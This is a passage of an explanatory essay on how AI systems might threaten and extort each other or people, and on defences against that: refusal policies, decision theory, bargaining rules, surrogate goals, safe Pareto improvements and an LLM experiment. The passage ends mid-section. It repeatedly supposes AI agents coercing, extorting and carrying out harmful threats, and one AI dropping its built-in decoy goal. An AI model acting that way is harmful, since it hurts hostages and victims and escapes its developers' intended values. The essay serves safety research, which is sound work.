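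The experiment by Heinicke and colleagues gives some idea of how often people carry out a harm that gains them nothing. Players with the destructive option used it in fewer than 3% of negotiations, and were more likely to use it when failed talks had left them with little and their partner with a lot. The researchers explain this with a model that combines impulsiveness with spite, which they measure from 0, for a player who cares only about her own payoff, to 1, for one who cares only about her share of the total. If talks fail and a player is due 30 tokens against her partner's 60, the model predicts that she will prefer destruction if her spite is above about 0.52. The threshold rises to 0.82 if she is due 60 and her partner 30.

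In most situations, players expected the option to be used much more often than it was. People may therefore give in to threats that few threateners would carry out, which makes bluffing more profitable.

To make spite less likely, Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their absolute performance and removing unnecessary zero-sum games from training. They would still want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, because otherwise it couldn't deter anyone. An AI with a reputation for being less spiteful might get worse offers from its rivals, though they expect this effect to be small because rivals may know little about what determines the AI's preferences. They are not confident that developers can reduce spite in an AI that already has the wrong goals.

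### How likely it is on a large scale

There is no reliable estimate of how likely AI systems are to carry out threats on a vast scale. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. There is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have an incentive to use their resources for something other than causing suffering. The second reason is weaker for threats, because a threatener can cause suffering as a tactic without wanting it. Even then, DiGiovanni notes, both sides would have an incentive to avoid an outcome that is worse for everyone.

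Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights should be rare among AGIs because they are rare among people today. He replies that AGIs could make firmer commitments and prove them more easily. Some might be harder to retaliate against. They might also care less about their reputation, partly because they may not expect to meet many other powerful agents. He adds that people do make brutal threats where nobody keeps order.

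These are good reasons not to rely on the human record, but some of them could also make carried-out threats rarer. If threateners can prove they are serious, more victims may give in. An extortionist that expects to meet nobody else has no reason to punish one victim as a warning to others. Kokotajlo doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

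*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a more optimistic post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, could avoid being swayed by other agents' commitments by not simulating those agents until it had made its own commitments. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that the proposal might keep a clash from becoming a disaster if the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

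*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is more pessimistic about conflicts between AI and people. It argues that each side is likely to misjudge the other because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and their workings hard to interpret, and because AI systems may analyse the same information differently from people. Two AGIs that could read each other's code might not have these difficulties.

A lot may depend on which abilities AI systems acquire first. Clifton describes a possible period in which they can start destructive conflicts but can't yet examine each other's workings or design trustworthy successors. They might then be little better than people at settling disputes, and any permanent commitments they made would still bind them after they improved.

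## Refusing to give in

An agent that everyone knows will never give in has little to fear from a selfish threatener. In the example with three fallbacks, a threatener that threatens the people gains 49 if the protector gives in, but loses 2 if the protector refuses and it carries out the threat. If it is certain the protector will refuse, it does better not to make the threat. The protector then keeps its 49 and nobody gets hurt. But once a threatener has made the threat and bound itself to carry it out, refusing looks foolish, because the protector loses 100 by refusing and only 49 by giving in.

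The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then cheerfully invites the robber to kill the children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away. Most victims have no such drug, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent could refuse without one.

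### Choosing an act or a policy

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the act it expects to cause the best outcome. One that follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that both kinds of agent are easy to blackmail.

In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Like Alice with her timer, she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

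A victim who follows either theory will pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1 million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* instead. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure and picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account how others respond when they predict it. If the procedure leads the agent to pay, the blackmailer runs the program and the agent loses $1,000, but if it leads the agent to refuse, the blackmailer never runs it. The agent therefore refuses, and would do so even after receiving the blackmail letter.

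An agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same answer because it decides what to do after each possible observation before it observes anything, then sticks to that plan. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call this policy selection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They argue that it does better than deciding after each observation whenever the two methods disagree, because a policy can always include reacting to what the agent has seen.

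Blackmailers sometimes misjudge their victims. If this one mistook a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000, refusing would cost $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. If she made that mistake more than once in 1,000 times, an agent following functional decision theory would pay.

In general, such an agent refuses if the demand is greater than the harm multiplied by the chance that a refuser will face the threat anyway. A protector facing a demand of 49 and a harm of 100 should refuse if that chance is below 49%. If the threatener asked for only 1, the chance would have to be below 1%. A threatener may therefore do best against such an agent by combining a terrible harm with a modest demand.

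Functional decision theory has little support among academic philosophers, although the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper presenting it, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a journal, which rejected it, and that he thinks their account is wrong. A hostile post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, claims that no academic decision theorists adopt the theory, including Levinstein.

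Another post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that the theory answers the question of which commitments an agent should make, while its supposed rivals answer a different one. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni worries that people confuse commitments with intentions. An agent that only intends to refuse could still give in, so it may not get the benefits of commitment.

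This dispute matters less for coercion than it might seem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent following causal decision theory would pay to bind itself to refusal before the blackmailer made her prediction. Either kind of agent can therefore refuse, as long as it can bind itself in time and the threatener can see that it has done so.

### When neither side will adapt

Threateners can choose policies too. The table shows the payoffs in the three-fallback example when each side has chosen its policy in advance, with the threatener's payoff listed first in each cell and the protector's second.

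| | Protector pays if threatened | Protector always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener checks first and threatens only payers** | 49, −49 | 0, 0 |
| **Threatener always threatens and follows through** | 49, −49 | −2, −100 |

The protector does best to refuse a threatener that checks and to pay one that doesn't. Checking never leaves the threatener worse off against either kind of protector in the table. But some protectors might adapt, refusing threateners that check and paying those that never do. Suppose all the others refuse everyone. Compared with checking, never checking then gains the threatener 49 when it meets a protector that adapts and loses it 2 when it meets one that doesn't, so it does better on average by never checking if more than about 4% of protectors adapt. A threatener that never checks harms the people whenever it meets a protector that refuses everyone.

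It is unclear whether the two sides could avoid this by reading each other's source code. Doing so solves the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating. Each can run a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann looks for a similar result for extortion and finds "no obvious solution". The threatener might give up after reading that the victim will refuse. It seems just as plausible to him that the victim would give in after reading that the threatener will follow through. He can't say which of them would benefit if both became better at prediction.

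DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains that bargaining differs from the prisoner's dilemma because the players want different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players want to move to the same better outcome and need only a way to trust each other.

A policy of refusal works if the threatener adapts its own policy to it. But the refuser deliberately doesn't adapt to the threatener's policy, and DiGiovanni asks why the threatener shouldn't do the same. Two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demands are back in a game of Chicken. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since aggressive demands are risky, but doesn't think updatelessness guarantees it.

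Yudkowsky defended updatelessness in a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to hide from information, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still had to decide which information to act on. Letting the agent's actions depend on what others do helps it respond well to some agents but lets others exploit it. Agents that start with different beliefs will make this trade-off differently, and their policies may clash.

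Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Making a machine smarter helps it beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself that is equally smart. Smarter agents will likewise find better ways to both cooperate and cheat, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

### Why refusers might have the advantage

Those who favour refusal argue that victims should disregard a threatener's stubbornness if it became stubborn to make them give in. Mikhail Samin defends this view in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and in the comments on the post. One commenter pointed out that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. If agents give way to anything that can't be reasoned with, threateners have a reason to make themselves impossible to reason with.

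Samin replied that a good decision-maker swerves for natural boulders, but not for an agent that made itself as immovable as a boulder because it expected others to swerve. If nobody swerves for such agents, nobody gains by becoming one. This reply does identify a difference between the two sides, since the world starts without threats and the threatener has to act to change that.

The victim still has to tell the two kinds of boulder apart. Suppose a vengeful AI hurts anyone who refuses its demands. If it became vengeful by accident in training, it is a natural boulder, and refusing will not make such AIs rarer. If it rewrote its own goals to become a better extortionist, it is a manufactured one. The two might behave identically, so the victim would need to know the threatener's history.

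There is also no agreed mathematical version of the decision theory from which Samin's conclusions would follow. When a commenter asked for one, another recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem.

Victims could also gain an advantage by cooperating with each other. A commenter on Samin's post suggests this might favour a world without threats, but adds that other factors could favour the opposite. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann mentions that an updateless agent might choose its policy as if it didn't yet know whether it would be a threatener or a victim. Since extortion does more harm than good overall, the agent might decide never to extort anyone, even when it could profit. For this to work, the agents must reason so similarly that one agent's choice is strong evidence of what the others will choose. AI systems with different designs may not be that similar.

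Samin proposes a milder policy, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that lets victims give in some of the time. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder who considers $5 fair could accept an offer of $4 with a probability just below five in six. The proposer would then average slightly less than $5 by trying to keep $6, so she has no reason to make the unfair offer. But if she makes it anyway, perhaps because she has a different idea of fairness, they will usually still reach a deal.

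This policy is much less useful when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. Bob could pay Alice just under a third of the time without making her threat profitable. But the protector in the three-fallback example would have to refuse, and let the threatener harm the people, at least 96% of the time, which is hardly different from always refusing.

If refusal can't be relied on to prevent threats, influencing the agents that would make them may be just as important. In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, Baumann compares threats to killings in a war. Each killing involves one soldier who kills and one who dies, so stopping a randomly chosen soldier from killing would save as many lives on average as stopping others from killing him. By the same reasoning, preventing an AI from making threats is about as valuable as preparing it to face them. This holds only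 if we know nothing about which AI systems are likely to make threats. If most threats come from a few badly designed systems that careful developers can't influence, those developers should concentrate on how their own systems respond.

### Bargaining rules that discount threats

Another approach is to change how agents divide the gains from an agreement. In Nash's model, a threatener profits from a hostile fallback because both sides know they will split the gains starting from that fallback. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces the problem to an assumption behind the coco value, that having more options never leaves an agent worse off.

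The game of Chicken shows why one might reject this assumption. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel will do well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she gets a steering wheel, her opponent can start demanding that she sometimes swerve. Similarly, Diffractor would pay a lot to someone who, by chance, had no option but to do terrible harm unless paid, but sees no reason to pay the same to someone who has other options.

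Diffractor's first proposal is to count only fallbacks that are in equilibrium, meaning that each side would still choose its own fallback if talks failed. In the three-fallback example, the threatener's best choice if talks fail is to walk away, so the settlement would start from there and the protector would pay nothing. But many games have more than one equilibrium. In Chicken, one favours the first driver and another favours the second, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. It is also unclear how to apply the rule when more than two agents can form alliances.

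A commenter objected that agents that choose policies would still pick hostile fallbacks. Diffractor dismisses such a fallback because the threatener wouldn't want to carry it out once talks had failed, but this assumes that the threatener decides case by case. An updateless threatener would choose its fallback in advance for its effect on the talks, just as an updateless victim chooses to refuse for its effect on threateners. Anyone who uses policy selection to justify refusal can't easily deny that threateners could use it too.

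The same commenter noticed that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If a threatener came to gain slightly more than a fiftieth of a unit from each unit the protector lost, it would sincerely prefer harming the people to walking away. Harming them would then count as a legitimate fallback, so the rule could encourage threateners to become spiteful.

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two agents, it works as if they tossed a coin to decide who commits first. The first agent chooses an action, assuming that the second will respond in its own interest, and can offer the second just enough to make it cooperate. The second agent can then suggest a better joint plan and keep any extra gains, as long as the first gets at least what it had secured. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the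 two possible orders.

If the threatener in the three-fallback example goes first and commits to harming the people, they will suffer no matter what the protector does next, so the protector has no reason to pay. The threatener therefore does best by walking away. It also does best by walking away if the protector goes first. The ROSE value is 0 for both, whereas under Nash's rule the protector would have paid 49.

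Conditional threats are harder to exclude. Suppose the protector has hardware worth 20 to either side, and the threatener can build a machine that harms the people unless the protector hands over the hardware. If the threatener goes first, it builds the machine, and the protector gives up the hardware to avoid a loss of 100. If the protector goes first, it commits to keeping the hardware, and the threatener has no reason to build the machine. The threatener gets 20 if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, for an average of 10.

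The threatener would still get 10 if the machine could do ten times as much harm. Under this rule, a threatener needs to threaten a harm worse than the loss of the hardware, but gains nothing by looking for the worst one. That would remove much of the danger, though not the incentive to make threats. The rule also doesn't settle which side should give way. The coin toss is a compromise between the case where threateners commit first and the case where victims do.

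The rule can also underpay honest sellers. One commenter imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Since he gains nothing by throwing it away, the ROSE value gives him about a cent for it, however much the customer wants it. He could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes. But a rule that gives no weight to destroying things out of spite will also give little weight to withholding them, which is how sellers usually get a good price.

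These rules also help only if both sides accept them. DiGiovanni makes this point about a different procedure, in which each side makes a series of offers, each slightly worse for both of them than the last, until they find one they can both accept. An AI that wants only paperclips may prefer not to take part, because it expects a human-friendly AI to back down without the procedure, or because it fears that the friendly AI would demand more once it knew that the procedure had ruled out the worst kinds of conflict.

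### When hostages pay for the refusal

So far, harm to hostages has counted only as a loss to the protector. Hostages might reasonably object to being sacrificed for a good bargaining policy.

In 2016 the philosopher Johann Frick imagined a man called Jones, who has no friends or dependants. Jones comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you give him $20. Frick thinks you have a duty to pay, because you can prevent something awful at a trivial cost. But *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, seems to permit you to refuse, and Frick considers this a problem for the theory.

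A 2024 reply defends refusal. It argues that rational people have a special responsibility for their own welfare, and that Jones can save his life without giving anything up, by putting down the gun. As long as he can do that, you aren't obligated to pay him, no matter how bad his death would be or how little you would have to pay, just as any number multiplied by zero is zero. Paying him would still be permissible.

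According to the reply, the case is really a problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. They might have to say that you should cut off your little finger if Jones demanded that instead. Utilitarians could answer that paying encourages more people to behave like Jones. But if thirty people refused to pay him before he shot himself, they would have saved only $600 between them, which isn't worth a life.

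This defence of refusal does not extend to hostages. If Jones points his gun at a man called Smith, then on this view you should pay, because Smith can't save himself by changing his mind. On the same view, you should pay even if Jones has locked himself into a bomb belt that only your $20 is certain to stop, because he can no longer end the danger, though he is to blame for it. A threatener that leaves its hostages' fate to an unstoppable program combines the two cases, because the hostages are innocent and only the victim can save them.

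Refusing can therefore be justified only by the other people it protects. Suppose that 98% of hostages survive if the protector pays, as with insured kidnap victims, and that none survive if it refuses. If a policy of paying attracts 100 threats, two hostages die. If a policy of refusing prevents 95 of those threats, five hostages still die. Refusing saves lives directly only if it prevents more than 98 of the threats. It might also save lives indirectly by keeping resources from the threatener, which could matter a great deal if they would be used to take more hostages.

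Even if refusal saves lives overall, the hostages who die are not the people it saves. They might have agreed to the policy beforehand if it lowered everyone's risk of being taken hostage, which is a reason to choose and announce a policy before anyone is in danger. This reasoning doesn't apply to minds that a threatener creates to use as hostages. They didn't exist beforehand, so they had no earlier risk for the policy to reduce, and once they exist, only giving in or rescue can help them.

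A protector might try to compromise by refusing all threats to its property and giving in only to save lives. But a threatener that learned of this policy would have nothing to gain by threatening property, so it would have a strong incentive to threaten people instead.

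## Redirecting threats to something harmless

Refusal protects hostages only if it stops agents from threatening them. Another approach is to accept that agents will make threats and that some will carry them out, but try to ensure nobody suffers when they do.

Suppose Alice can get money from Bob by threatening to kill him. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob changes his own preferences so that he also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Bob may still pay, because he would hate the sphere to exist, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, she only makes a harmless piece of metal. Preventing the sphere is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent takes as seriously as its real ones but that does no harm if violated.

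People can't easily change what they care about, though Baumann wonders whether outrage at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like this. Developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it a year later.

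In the example with three fallbacks, the protector would lose 100 and the threatener 2 if the threatener harmed the people, and the predicted payment was 49. Suppose the protector's developers make it also disvalue the creation of a certain sphere by 100, and the threatener would lose 1.9 by making one. Threatening to make a sphere then yields 49.05, slightly more than threatening the people, so a selfish threatener switches. If talks fail one time in ten, the threatener makes a sphere those times and doesn't harm the people.

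But the protector still loses about 49 whenever it gives in. Extortion stays as profitable as before, and a malicious threatener could use the proceeds to become more powerful. Baumann accepts that this part of the problem needs other solutions, which developers could combine with a surrogate goal.

### What makes a good surrogate

An AI shouldn't neglect its real goals to pursue the surrogate. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size almost never occur by chance, so the AI can ignore them until somebody makes a threat. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which the AI disvalues a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. The AI would then have to tell threats from offers of trade, which is difficult when nobody agrees on the default, as with Alice's pump.

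The threatener also shouldn't be able to attack both goals at once. If Bob's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would violate both that goal and his wish to live. Even when the goals are unrelated, a threatener that wants more pressure might threaten to make the sphere *and* kill Bob. Baumann proposes that Bob's disvalue grow without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that a threatener can make a stronger threat by threatening a larger sphere. This works only while larger spheres remain an easier way to put pressure on Bob than murder.

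A surrogate goal must also be credible, because threateners act on what they believe about their victims. If Alice thinks Bob's new goal is a ruse, she will still threaten his life, which leaves him no worse off than if he had never changed. Once he has changed, he has a reason to keep quiet about it, since anyone who knows he cares about the sphere can use it against him. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

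Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with leaving the AI's other goals undisturbed. Observers learn what an agent wants largely by watching what it does. If a protector devotes many resources to guarding people and none to preventing spheres, threateners will conclude that it cares about people rather than spheres. It could waste some resources on preventing spheres to convince them that it does want to prevent them, or its developers could make its goals open to inspection.

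Finally, the surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If threateners gained less by threatening to make the sphere than by threatening Bob's life, they would have a reason to punish anyone who adopted such a goal, and they would do so by attacking what the victim cared about before the change. If they gained more, the surrogate would encourage extortion. Making a sphere is legal, unlike murder, so threatening to make one may already be too attractive, and new mining technology could make it more so. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to attack along with the original goal.

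A surrogate goal is harder to match to the original goal when many agents share the original. Bob's relatives don't want him to die either. If each relative chose a different surrogate, a threat to make Bob's sphere would pressure only Bob, while a threat to his life would pressure the whole family, so Alice might prefer to threaten his life. If everyone chose the same sphere, Bob would face threats meant for strangers. The surrogates would need to overlap as much as the original goals do. Many AI systems may care about the same people, so their developers would have to coordinate their choice of surrogates, and each might gain by quietly choosing a different one.

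### When the threatener knows more about its costs

The threatener in the sphere example switched because making the sphere was slightly less burdensome, at 1.9 instead of 2. Developers could set such a small margin only if they knew how burdensome each threat would be for the threatener, which depends on things like its reputation and how third parties would react.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener that knows its own costs and threatens whichever goal is cheaper to attack. Suppose each cost varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. The developers can choose how much cheaper the surrogate is on average, but a threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat can demand more. By the bargaining formula, half of its saving comes out of the victim's pocket. For a fully credible threat, Baumann's equations give these results:

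| How much cheaper the surrogate is to attack, on average | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Victim's average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Suppose the original threat would do 100 units of harm, and the threatener carries it out one time in ten. A surrogate that is 2 units less burdensome to carry out then prevents 9.2 units of harm on average, at a loss of 1.03. If the threat would do only 10 units of harm, the same surrogate would prevent 0.92, which is less than the loss. Private information therefore weakens the case for surrogate goals least where the threatened harm is greatest.

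The threatener may also be unsure how much the AI cares about the sphere, while knowing that it cares about people. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows that a cautious threatener may then prefer to target people. For one type of cautious threatener, if its estimates for the sphere are commonly wrong by a factor of 2.7, the sphere has to look about 65% more vulnerable than the people before the threatener will switch. If they are commonly wrong by a factor of 7.4, the sphere has to look more than seven times as vulnerable, which would mean a severe loss of bargaining power. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners would be so cautious.

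### Whether an AI would keep its decoy

Yudkowsky independently proposed a similar idea in the Arbital essay where he argued that an AI's values reveal the best threat against it. He gives the AI the utility function *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* is human values and *W* is a decoy. Under *W*, the worst possible event is a certain long, arbitrary number being written on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write the number. The decoy would also help if a cosmic ray reversed the AI's goal, because the AI would fill the universe with slips of paper bearing the number, which is no worse for people than filling it with paperclips.

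Yudkowsky concluded that this wouldn't work. The AI would realise that its aversion to the number was the only reason anyone had to write it, so it would leave *W* out of its successor's design. He considered using an event that would happen at least once anyway, which would give the AI a reason to go on caring about it. But the developers would then have to weight *W* so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else.

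Baumann agrees that an AI might want to drop its surrogate goal or protect it with a second one. He replies that the AI could commit to keeping its values, perhaps by caring about that for its own sake, though he admits that a ban on all changes might also prevent good ones. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It could treat threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to people, if that policy served its original goals best.

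Yudkowsky's objection seems stronger for the cosmic ray than for extortion. An AI that deleted its decoy would again face threats against people, which it disvalues just as much, so it would more likely replace the decoy with another. A single replacement wouldn't harm people, but a threatener that expected the AI to keep changing decoys couldn't rely on any of them and might go back to threatening people.

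Yudkowsky preferred early AI systems that carry out limited tasks and contain no description of fates worse than death. Such a system would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them could give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". He accepted that any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small error away from destroying it. But fates worse than death are a much narrower target, so he thought developers could stay far from them.

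In the earlier example, the protector valued a good life at 1, no life at 0 and a life of torture at −10. If its scale stopped at 0, it would lose 1 whether a threatener killed someone or tortured them. The threatener would gain nothing by threatening torture instead of death, and could extract at most 1 unit, compared with up to 11 before. Baumann mentions a related proposal by Armstrong, which limits the size of threats by cutting off the utility function at a certain level.

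The drawback is that the AI really would be indifferent, so it wouldn't give up 2 units to save someone from torture even when nobody was making a threat. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected, an AI forced to choose between human extinction and something worse wouldn't care which happened, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned the idea behind surrogate goals into a general theory. In its example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each can use its army either to claim the desert or to guard its own borders. The payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first.

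| | Country 2 claims | Country 2 backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 backs down** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts more than its own, so it can't say how likely war is.

The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders to claim the desert. If both leaders claimed it, there would be no war and each country would get a payoff of 1. But if only one country disarmed, the other would invade, and the unarmed country would lose 5 while the invader would gain 5.

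Both countries can solve this by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives still face the numbers in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. But choices that would have started a war now lead only to a quarrel between the two leaders.

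A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off no matter how the original game would have been played. In one equilibrium of this game, each representative claims the desert one time in four, so there is a one in sixteen chance of war. In that case, the change prevents the war and raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because the change helps them if there would have been a war and makes no difference otherwise.

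The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

One player can sometimes make such an improvement alone, as a victim would by adopting a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player able to commit itself has reason to leave the other side no worse off, because people often retaliate against commitments that treat them unfairly. In experiments with offers like the one in Samin's $10 example, the players often split the money equally, although standard theory predicts that the second player will settle for almost nothing.

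### The temptation to bargain harder

Once a clash is harmless, each country has a reason to become bolder. Under the countries' real payoffs, claiming the desert is better than backing down whatever the other country does, since it yields 1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1. If country 1 could secretly tell its representative the real payoffs, the representative would always claim the desert, and country 2's representative, still treating a clash as a disaster, might give way. The improvement therefore works only if the instructions are binding and both sides can see them.

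The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda cites a critique by Kovařík, who mainly objects that the usual framing is unrealistic. Real agents make many other decisions before and after they adopt a surrogate goal, and nothing binds all of those decisions. For example, several developers might give their AI systems surrogate goals. A developer loses 49 each time its AI pays, but loses nothing it cares about when its AI refuses, because only the sphere is lost. If developers copy whatever has worked best for others, their systems will refuse more and more often, and threateners will learn they have to threaten people again. Threateners may also make threats they wouldn't have dared to make when the consequences were worse.

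This objection is strongest if threateners can't tell one AI from another. If they can see which systems still take their surrogate goals as seriously as their real ones, they can threaten those surrogate goals, and developers who cheat will lose the protection.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on conditions that would remove the temptation. One is that an AI should make the same demands as it would if the other side had declined to take part. A stricter one is that it should make the same demands as if it had *known in advance* that the other side would decline. An AI that demands 60% of some resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no harmless fallback.

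Timing may also matter. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain has something to lose if threats against that goal succeed or fail badly, so it has no reason to become reckless. According to the research agenda, developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, if they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve.

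### Programs that renegotiate

The countries in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example had no estimate of how likely war was. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines what agents would do if they had definite, possibly mistaken, beliefs about each other. In the paper's model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

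In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to client A and 1 to client B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield, both will insist on their own client's favourite and there will be no meeting. A *renegotiating* program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Here, both could propose the third slot whenever the original plans clash.

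DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer a program of this kind, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for its willingness to renegotiate and it breaks ties in favour of renegotiation. Under similar assumptions, each player will get at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, which is 1 for each client here. Suppose a protector can pay 49 or refuse and lose 100. The guarantee would limit its loss to 49 even if it refused. The threatener might get nothing after a refusal, and would then have no reason to provoke one by demanding more.

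The players can't be sure of doing better than this. The theory also assumes that everyone takes part and can read the other side's code exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk says one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

### Payments, waste and outside bets

Many games have no harmless outcome that could replace the worst one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for improvements in such games by using *token games*. In a token game, the players first commit to a real action for each combination of symbolic moves, then make those moves, for instance by writing them on slips of paper.

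Players who can also commit to paying each other have more ways to improve the result. In one version of Chicken, the drivers get 6 and 1 if only the first dares, and 1 and 5 if only the second does. Suppose that, on the slips, only the second driver dares. In reality, the drivers can have only the first dare and pay the second 4, which leaves them with 2 and 5. The other payoffs have to change in proportion so that the drivers have the same reasons for choosing each move. The improvement is safe, but a crash is still far from harmless to the first driver, since its value rises only from −9 to −6.

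Players can sometimes find an improvement by committing to waste some of their own utility, because some outcomes would otherwise be too good to fit the structure of the original game. In two-player games where a plain token game offers no improvement, however, waste can help only one of the players.

In the most ambitious proposal, the drivers sell an outsider a certificate before they play, and its holder gets paid if their slips say "crash". Suppose the drivers get 5 and 1 if only one dares, 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. They agree that whatever the slips say, they will actually play an outcome worth 6 in total, so they never crash. If the slips say "crash", both swerve and each pays the certificate holder 12, which leaves them with −9 each, as in a real crash. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the certificate is worth two thirds of a unit on average. Selling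 it at that price raises their expected total from 5.33 to 6.

This arrangement replaces physical harm with a debt, which would be desirable when hostages are threatened. But the buyer must be unable to influence the game, and the price must stay hidden until the players have moved. The players also need enough money to make the loss as bad as the harm it replaces, which would be difficult if the harm were torture on a vast scale.

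Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all their methods except the outside bets on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Payments and waste both made improvements substantially more common, and payments combined with token games helped most. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since one player can gain at the other's expense, and players who insist on different improvements have to bargain again.

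### Tests on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Conitzer and three colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The surrogate goal was to stop threateners from burning their own money. With GPT-4's help, the researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The harmful threat is to spend money spreading rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount.

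Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide for the victim whether to give in. The researchers wanted it to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the harmful one before they changed anything.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others often gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models did so about as often as they gave in to harmful ones. The researchers suspect this is because models see few pointless threats in training. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the victim probably has some reason to dread it. The researchers therefore added instructions to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones, so the results don't show how models respond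 to threats without them.

They compared four methods:

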